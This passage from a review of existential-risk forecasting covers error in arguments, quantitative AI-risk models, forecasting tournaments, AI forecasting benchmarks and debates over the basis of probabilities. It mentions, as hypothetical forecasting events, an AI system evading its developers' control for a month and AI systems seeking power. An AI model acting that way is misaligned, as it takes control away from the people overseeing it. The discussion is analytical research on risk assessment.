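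P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, but if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If we assume instead that a flawed argument would mean a risk of one in ten thousand, the total is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

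A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may well be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results.

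They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The scientific theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through such a slip, because one piece of software used imperial units while another expected metric ones. If each of the three has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about three in a thousand.

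Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that doubt usually raises a tiny estimate, because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. Doubt therefore matters greatly for Fouchier's calculation of one laboratory escape in 33 billion years. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning has a serious flaw, and the true rate in that case is 0.01% a year, the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, then the annual risk is about one in a million, some 33,000 times what he calculated. The same 1% of doubt would hardly change Carlsmith's estimate of 5%.

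Ord and colleagues say a second, independent argument helps answer the objection that no calculation could establish that a risk is tiny, because nobody can rule out a flaw. If each of two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. This works only if they could fail for different reasons. Two calculations that use the same data and the same theory may share the same flaw.

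The method's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the argument fails. No calculation supports that number, yet it determines nearly the whole answer in these examples. It should come from what we would have believed without the argument, and people disagree about that too. The formula gives us good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but we can't use it to decide whether the estimate should instead be one in a million or one in ten million.

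### Quantitative models of AI risk

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model the risks of large-scale harm, using "state of the art" methods that it doesn't define. Since 2025 several groups have tried to supply such methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps:

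1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on benchmarks.
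5. Ask experts how much a system with a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times, to get a range for the total damage.

They question experts using a version of the IDEA protocol, and are also trying out language models as a substitute where experts are scarce.

Small changes at each stage can combine into a large change in expected damage. In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. Each attack has four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $62.5 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each stage to 60%, the expected damage roughly doubles to $130 million. If AI also doubles the number of groups, the damage rises to about $260 million. A benchmark that tested only one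 stage would miss most of this increase.

These models are a long way from estimating existential risk. Their main application so far is to cyberattacks, with harm measured in dollars. Murray and colleagues also intend the method for biological weapons and loss of control, but nobody has comparable records of attacks or damage to start from for those risks.

Jackson and colleagues describe another approach, using a Bayesian network to judge whether AI-enabled cyberattacks have passed a limit set by a regulator. The network can include defences as well as attackers' abilities. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it has difficulty representing how attacks prompt better defences, which then prompt new attacks.

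Researchers drawing on a workshop with 22 experts list the main problems still to solve. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which the researchers say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Modelling these links quickly becomes laborious, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. Adding detail can also make an estimate worse if experts have to guess the extra numbers.

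A model of a few scenarios also leaves out the harm from all the others, so if the individual estimates are sound, its total is better read as a lower bound. A lower bound can still help someone decide which safeguard to buy first, but it isn't enough to show that a system is safe.

Validation is the hardest problem. Engineers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. Researchers could run a trial to measure how much an AI system helps novices with one stage of an attack, then compare the result with the experts' estimate for that stage. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, which may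 be all that a government needs to know. Using language models as experts could undermine these checks, because their judgements may not be independent and some would in effect be assessing themselves.

### Which early events would change the forecast?

Splitting a risk into steps can also help people decide what to watch for. In a conditional tree, a forecaster names an event that could happen in the next few years and estimates the final risk twice, once if the event happens and once if it doesn't. The tree then branches to later events.

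Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will evade its developers' control for a month before 2030. She would raise her estimate to 3% if that happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 20% of 3% plus 80% of 0.5% is 1%. On average, learning the answer would change her estimate by 0.8 percentage points. An event that would raise her estimate to 20%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would change it by about 0.4 points on average. That event is less useful to watch for, because she will probably learn only that it didn't happen.

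In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of this method. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change their minds about AI risk, and turned the results into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions resolving in 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Eight is a small sample, and AI experts might not find the same questions informative.

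The institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk found such a difference. For the concerned side, the most informative questions were mostly about whether researchers learn to align AI with human aims. For the sceptics, they were about lethal new technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its abilities, although people often discuss both.

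People who make a conditional forecast are also predicting how much they will change their own minds, and they may change them less than they said they would. If they record their answers beforehand, others can compare those answers with their later estimates as the questions for 2030 resolve.

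## Does accuracy on short-range questions show whom to believe?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check who had been right. Accurate forecasters held much the same range of views about extinction as inaccurate ones, so their accuracy gives us little reason to prefer any particular estimate of that risk.

### How to score a forecast

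The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability a forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

Under this rule, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so should expect an average score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). If she says 100% to sound decisive or 60% to sound cautious, she should expect a worse average, 0.20.

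It also rewards more than calibration. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster scores better by giving high probabilities on days when it rains and low ones on days when it doesn't.

Extinction forecasts can't be scored usefully in this way. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' median of 1% will score 0.0001, the experts' 6% will score 0.0036, and a forecast of zero will get a perfect score. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The lowest forecast will therefore get the best score in every future where someone can calculate it, whatever the true risk was. A single outcome is also weak evidence about a probability. We would need roughly a hundred comparable centuries to distinguish a 1% risk from a 6% risk by counting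 how many ended in extinction.

Another weakness of the Brier score for this subject is that it barely separates small probabilities. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.01%. They score 0.98 and 0.9998, almost the same, although the second was far more wrong. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them clearly, at 4.6 and 9.2, and is infinitely bad for someone who said zero. But even this score is of little use for telling forecasters apart until some of the unlikely events happen.

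### The 38 questions

The resolved XPT questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the distance from the middle of a group to its third percentile.

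However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median of their forecasts beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a fair defence of the participants, but it makes the results less useful for judging existential risk. A forecaster who habitually expects little to happen can do well on such questions, and would also do well on questions about catastrophe until one occurred. We can't tell from her score whether she would recognise an exception.

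The largest surprises were about AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI systems actually achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
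| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts were closer than the superforecasters, but the results still surprised them. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

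By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

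In all these examples the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. So we can't conclude that people who expect rapid change are generally better or worse forecasters.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is useful to know because a strong link would have been hard for one side to dismiss. But the comparison could have missed a moderate link. Even with all 169 participants, a true correlation weaker than about 0.15 would usually fail to reach significance. Scores from 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look smaller.

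### How much should the AI results count?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to measure this. Suppose we start with even odds between two views of AI progress, the experts' and the superforecasters'. Each time something happens, we multiply the odds by the probability the experts gave it divided by the probability the superforecasters gave it. The four ratios in the table multiply to about 65. If it were valid to simply multiply them, the odds would become about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view, and we would be over 98% confident in it.

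That would be a mistake, because the four results are not independent. Much the same improvement in language models produced all of them. Once we know that AI did surprisingly well on MATH, its score on MMLU is no longer very surprising.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of reaching each result if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. The experts give fast progress a 29% chance, and the superforecasters give it 10%. Their probabilities for any one result are then 24.6% and 9.8%, almost exactly the two groups' actual averages across the four questions.

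The two groups should be compared by the chance each gave to all four results happening. This was 29% × 0.8⁴, or 11.9%, for the experts and 10% × 0.8⁴, or 4.1%, for the superforecasters, ignoring the slow case, which adds almost nothing. The ratio is 2.9, which moves even odds to about 74% in favour of the experts. Multiplying the separate ratios for the four results would give about 40, which is too high because, after the first result, the other three mostly confirm that progress is fast, and each group had already said how likely it thought that was.

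This still favours the experts, and a superforecaster who gave a low number for AI risk because she expected slow progress should now raise it. But the rise may be small. Suppose she put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, based on a risk of about 0.32% if progress was slow and three times that, about 0.95%, if it was fast. Becoming certain of fast progress would raise her estimate to 0.95%, less than a third of the experts' 3%.

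As the answers to Carlsmith's questions suggested, most of the disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes powerful, and a mathematics test has almost no bearing on that.

Sarma and colleagues describe further evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in these years. In an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both gave too low a probability to the scores AI went on to reach on benchmarks such as MATH. MATH was also one of the benchmarks in the XPT, so the two results are partly the same evidence. But *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of published predictions about 2025, found that most of them overestimated AI. Its author points out that people who publish bold short-range predictions tend to expect impressive results. Whether forecasters look too cautious or too excited therefore depends on whether they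 were invited to answer or volunteered.

### Forecasts over ten years or more

Extinction forecasts usually run to 2100, and hardly any forecasts that have been scored cover even a quarter of that time. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work led to the idea of superforecasters, asked people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last outcomes were known in 2022.

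Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They were better at identifying which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Over 10 and 25 years, they also clearly beat both a forecast of no change and a rule that used the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. On questions about borders, expertise made no detectable difference (0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for others), and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation.

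So some long-range political forecasting is possible, and expertise sometimes helps. The study is small, though. It had 13 participants in 1988, four of whom counted as proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997, 11 of whom did. Of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons over 25 years, five turned out to have the answer yes, and these concerned three countries, India in one round and Pakistan and North Korea in both. Participants also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, rounding anything nearer to zero than to 10% down to zero, and about 65% of all answers were zero. The results therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

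Tetlock and colleagues then asked how the scores would change if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. We can only score people on the history that happened, and a single catastrophe might have reversed our conclusion about whom to trust.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for estimates of the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 50 years and within 100 years, and the 100-year forecasts resolve in 2097.

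Older technology forecasts are plentiful but hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews a collection of them. One, from 1980, was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. That forecast was clear and nearly right, since the population reached about 6.1 billion. Many others are too vague to call true or false. Open Philanthropy notes that even a precise forecast can be hard to check, because the information needed may be secret or missing, or agencies may have stopped measuring the quantity.

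Comparing accuracy over short and long periods is also hard because people ask different questions about next month than about the next decade. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compared forecasts from public platforms but found too many such differences to draw a confident conclusion. A fair test would ask the same people the same questions over several time horizons, as Tetlock did.

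### The panel of AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a better source of evidence on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can eventually score their forecasts and see how they revise their views.

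In spring 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts did, but here the two groups nearly agree. If they still differ greatly about extinction, disagreement over when AGI will arrive can't be the main reason.

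The panel began in the summer of 2025, so few of its forecasts have had time to resolve, and nobody can yet say which members are most accurate. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports early signs from recent benchmark results that suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts in the XPT erred in the same direction. Someone using the panel's dates should probably move them earlier, though benchmarks have often improved faster than AI's usefulness in real work.

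### Do AI systems forecast as well as people?

AI systems can easily answer thousands of questions, so one that forecasts well would build up a record much faster than any person. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are about published statistics, such as share prices and economic indicators. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are more often about one-off events.

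In October 2025, superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best language model, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the lead had probably gone. It reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

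Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed this eight days later in a reply called "Not So Fast". It had two main objections, as Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, summarises them:

- The superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024. The AI systems had kept improving since then and had answered different questions.
- ForecastBench tells forecasters the current market price. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it may have mostly been copying them.

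The institute had already acknowledged the first problem. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare people and machines that answered different questions, and says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Dominus tested the second objection by calculating the score a forecaster would get from copying the market price. On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, copying scores about 71. The superforecasters scored about 76 and Cassi's system about 77. Of the 527 forecasters in the analysis, mostly AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so copying doesn't explain why Cassi's system tied with them. But both added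 fairly little to the information already in the market price.

The benchmark's own simple models did much better when they were given the market price. On market questions they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Copying the price exactly would have scored even higher. Systems that search for news should do better than these models without a price, but the result is still a reason for caution about forecasts of extinction, for which no market can supply a meaningful price.

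Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a more direct contest, which the forecasting site ran from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. The score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. The bots averaged −1.25, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave 60% to the right answer, a score of −1.25 is like the bots giving a little over 59%. A year earlier the bots scored −20, which is like giving 49%.

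These results suggest that by mid-2026 the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The professionals may still have been slightly ahead, since they took nine of the first ten places when ranked as individuals.

On questions that never resolve, such systems' forecasts are much easier to check for consistency than people's. A researcher could ask the same system about extinction in a thousand different wordings, in percentages and in odds, and measure how far its answers contradict one another. People would get tired or remember their earlier answers. But consistent answers can all be wrong, and a model trained on the human surveys may simply repeat their results.

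AI models might also let us test long-range forecasting without waiting decades. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1988, give it Tetlock's questions and many others like them, and score its 25-year forecasts immediately. But it is hard to keep later knowledge out. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews several claims that AI had matched top forecasters on past questions, and casts doubt on them because information about the outcomes may have leaked in. It also cites a study in which models told to pretend they didn't know the outcome performed very differently from models that really didn't know. The model would therefore have to be trained on old text alone, and there may not be enough of it to make a good forecaster. If the test worked, we would learn which methods of reasoning hold up over decades. But none of the past questions could have had human extinction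 as the outcome, because humanity survived.

### What the 2030 questions could show

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants can win prizes for accuracy on these as well as on the earlier ones, so they had a reason to answer carefully. The questions include:

- whether Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists;
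- spending on computer research in the United States, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services;
- the share of people in work or looking for it in the richer countries of the OECD;
- global temperature, and progress in solar and wind power, clean hydrogen and carbon capture;
- the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both groups expect to be about two;
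- whether nuclear weapons cause large numbers of casualties.

Some answers would be much more informative than others. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the odds move towards the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of nine, raising an even chance to 90%. If he doesn't, they move towards the superforecasters' view by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09, raising an even chance to 52%. The absence of AGI in 2030 would therefore be only weak evidence for an AI sceptic's view, since the experts also thought this by far the most likely result.

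We will learn even less from the forecasts of extinction from AI by 2030. Both groups' medians were so low that humanity's survival until then would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002.

The economic questions may help more, because they concern how much AI changes the world outside benchmarks. A large fall in the share of people working, for example, would be hard to reconcile with the view that society absorbs new technology slowly. The health and nuclear questions bear on how often dangerous events start, an early step in any estimate of catastrophe.

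The institute also wants to know whether the people who were accurate up to 2025 will be accurate again in 2030. If they aren't, accuracy over two or three years is a poor guide even to accuracy over eight, and we should give it very little weight when judging forecasts for 2100. If they are, and they also share a view about extinction, that view will deserve more weight than it has now. We will still have to judge how much more, because the 2030 questions can test whether someone foresees a pandemic or a fall in employment, but not whether she knows how often such an event would kill everyone.

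## Is a probability without a track record arbitrary?

If we can't use accuracy on other questions to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe, the estimates may have no basis. Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 3% couldn't defend that figure against 2.9%, and shouldn't have to. But the estimate is arbitrary in a damaging way if they also have no good reason to prefer it to 0.003%.

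### Three ways to convince a sceptic

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence, because the number alone would give them no reason to believe it. A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases (induction), reasoning from a reliable theory (deduction), or citing a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

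Induction works best when the same process produces the past cases and the next one, as with coin tosses. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for setting a premium. Political events, such as a country leaving the euro, are harder to estimate this way, and extinction from AI is harder still. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

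Deducing a probability requires a model of the world that people have reason to trust. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three because he has worked out everything about the man's search for a hidden jewel except which plaster bust contains it. Among existential risks, asteroids come closest to having such a model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it, which no physical theory covers.

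Past accuracy doesn't help if the new question is too different from the old ones. A good election forecaster who predicted an alien landing without giving evidence would convince nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor add that you can't tell from a track record whether someone overstates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. For the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

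This exaggerates the difficulty, because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Large errors are even easier to detect. If someone gives 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million, then after 300 such forecasts probably none of the events will have happened. If the true chance were 1%, at least one would have happened about 95% of the time. So researchers could test people on rare events if they asked about enough of them. But those events would be things like floods and bankruptcies, and skill at forecasting them might not carry over to extinction.

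Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right that none of the three methods can justify a whole estimate of AI risk, but some can justify parts of one. In Carlsmith's six steps, for example, measured trends bear on whether powerful systems will be feasible, while most of the later steps depend on argument.

They object only to governments using such forecasts to restrict people's freedom, for example by stopping developers from releasing open AI models, because a government owes people a justification that they can assess. They don't object to the forecasts as research or as a help to companies. An estimate could be too weak to justify a ban and still be better than a guess.

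### How much evidence does a claim need?

David Thorstad, who in 2021 put the risk from AI at one in five million, makes a more general complaint about evidence in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He asks where the 1% comes from in the argument that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make something a priority. Anyone can invent a story with high stakes, such as one in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. At most 100 mutually exclusive stories can each have a 1% chance, and people can imagine far more than that. Most must therefore have tiny probabilities, and someone who gives one of them 1% needs to argue for it.

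The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whose argument Thorstad was criticising, replied below the post that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He said Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default and demand arguments only from the other side. Thorstad is right that a frightening story deserves no particular probability just because someone can imagine it, but people have offered detailed arguments about AI and none for the carols.

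In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the hosts asked Thorstad how much of his disagreement with people worried about extinction was about priors. He said all of it was. After an hour's conversation, he said, both sides usually agree that there is little evidence, but one calls the claim crazy and the other calls it plausible. He thinks a forecast mixes truth, random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community, and he expects noise and bias to dominate when the subject is extinction.

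Suppose he is right, and a listener starts at 1 in 10,000 but could easily be wrong by a factor of 10. She hears a forecast of 1 in 10 that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Measured in orders of magnitude, the forecast's error is twice as large as hers, so she should give it a quarter of the weight she gives her own estimate. That means moving a fifth of the way towards it, to about 1 in 2,500. Another listener, who starts at 1 in 10 and hears an equally unreliable forecast of 1 in 10,000, should move only to about 1 in 40. Both have responded sensibly, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than 60.

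Thorstad also criticises what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". As researchers found that asteroids, volcanoes and climate change were unlikely to kill everyone, people who worry about extinction shifted their concern towards hazards that are harder to study, such as AI. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether they have evidence about the total risk that is separate from their estimates for each hazard. Suppose they give five hazards about a 2% chance each of causing extinction, 10% altogether, and research then rules out four. If separate evidence supports the 10% total, the estimate for the fifth hazard should rise to 10%. Otherwise it should stay at about 2%, or fall if the research showed that humanity is harder to kill than people had thought.

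Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, find similar faults in the field's methods. They say its definitions of existential risk are too vague for one analyst to reproduce another's assessment, because nobody has specified how much of humanity's potential must be lost or how likely the loss must be to last. They also think speculative hazards get priority because complete stories about them are easier to tell. Data limit what climate scientists can claim, while someone describing a future AI can imagine each step towards extinction. The resulting ranking of hazards partly reflects the researchers' preferences and imagination.

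They complain that the press has widely repeated Ord's one in six although nobody can easily check it, and that ordinary readers associate numbers with scientific authority. Forecasters can fix vague definitions by stating the severity and the period. The problem of imagination is harder to fix, since leaving out a hazard just because nobody has measured it would also distort the ranking.

titotal concludes that the estimates are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. One of his reasons is that nothing limits how wrong they can be. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still be sure it is between about ten thousand and a billion, which leaves room for an error of five orders of magnitude. A probability of extinction has no comparable lower limit. This is true, but errors near the bottom do little harm. If no government would act on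 a risk of one in a billion, it doesn't matter much if the true figure is one in a trillion.

Higher probabilities can cause confusion too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would reserve "optimist" for people whose figure was about a thousand times lower. Khan's number added little to a general impression, and listeners could easily misunderstand it.

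### What coherence requires

One reply to the critics is that a probability doesn't need past cases to make sense. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti then proved that anyone whose probabilities break the usual rules would accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, still describes coherence as freedom from a sure loss.

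Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a new pandemic starts before 2030 and a 60% chance that none does. To her, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a pandemic is worth $30, and one that pays $100 if there isn't is worth $60. If a bookmaker buys both tickets from her for $90, she loses $10 whatever happens, because she will owe $100 on one of them. If her probabilities added up to 110% instead, the bookmaker could sell her both tickets for $110, and she would again lose $10. She can avoid a guaranteed loss only if her probabilities add up to exactly 100%.

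In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave a version of the argument that doesn't involve bets, so it can cover extinction too. He started from rules for consistent choice, such as that someone who would prefer A to B if it rains, and also if it doesn't, should prefer A without knowing whether it will rain. He proved that anyone who follows all his rules acts as if they had given each event a probability and each outcome a value, and then chosen the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

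It can therefore make sense to assign a probability to something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they object that the particular numbers lack evidence.

Coherence does little to answer that complaint, because it permits almost any starting number. Someone can coherently put the chance of extinction at 99% or at one in a billion, as long as their other probabilities are consistent with it, so that the chances of extinction and survival add up to 100%.

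### What else could settle the starting number?

The least controversial of the further constraints philosophers have proposed is that beliefs should match known frequencies. If one patient in 100 reacts badly to a drug, and a doctor knows nothing else relevant about the next patient, the doctor should put the chance of a bad reaction at 1%. This rule can constrain some steps of an estimate, such as the rate of laboratory infections, but not the chance of extinction itself.

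Calibration is measured over a forecaster's whole record, so it is weak evidence about any single forecast. Suppose someone makes 1,000 forecasts of 1%, and the true risk is 1% in every case except extinction, where it is 90%. We should then expect about 10.9 of the events to happen instead of 10, a difference nobody could notice.

Another proposal is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. It works for dice but leads to paradoxes elsewhere. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's best-known example is a factory that makes cubes with sides no longer than 2 cm. If that is all we know, what is the chance that the next cube's sides are 1 cm or less?

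- If all lengths up to 2 cm are equally likely, the chance is 1 in 2.
- If all face areas up to 4 square centimetres are equally likely, it is 1 in 4.
- If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, it is 1 in 8.

These describe the same cubes, and nothing in the evidence favours one description over the others.

Extinction raises the same difficulty. If we treat extinction and survival as equally likely, the risk is 50%, but if we split survival into a good future and a bad one and treat all three outcomes as equally likely, it is 33%. Being indifferent about the size of the risk leads to the same problem. If the risk lies somewhere between one in a million and certainty, the overall probability of extinction is about 50% if every value in that range is equally likely, but about 7% if every order of magnitude is. It is 7% even though the risk is then as likely to be below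 0.1% as above it. Laplace's formula also relies on indifference.

### Does every probability have this problem?

A defender of the estimates can reply that ordinary probabilities are no better founded. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one we use. A smoker who runs marathons has one risk of a heart attack as a smoker and another as a runner. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this reference class problem affects versions of the other main accounts of probability too, though many philosophers have seen it as a difficulty only for people who define probability as frequency.

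On the classical account, for example, probability is a share of equally possible cases, so we have to decide how to divide the cases, as with the cubes. On the logical account, it is how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, so we have to decide how to describe the evidence. On a third account, it is the tendency of a physical arrangement to produce a result, so we have to decide what belongs to the arrangement. People who treat probability as a degree of belief constrained by known frequencies still have to choose which frequencies to follow.

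Some accounts of probability, such as the view that any coherent set of beliefs is acceptable, seem to avoid the problem. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why anyone should act on such probabilities. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a doctor who calls a patient's probability a degree of belief still doesn't know which facts about the patient should determine it.

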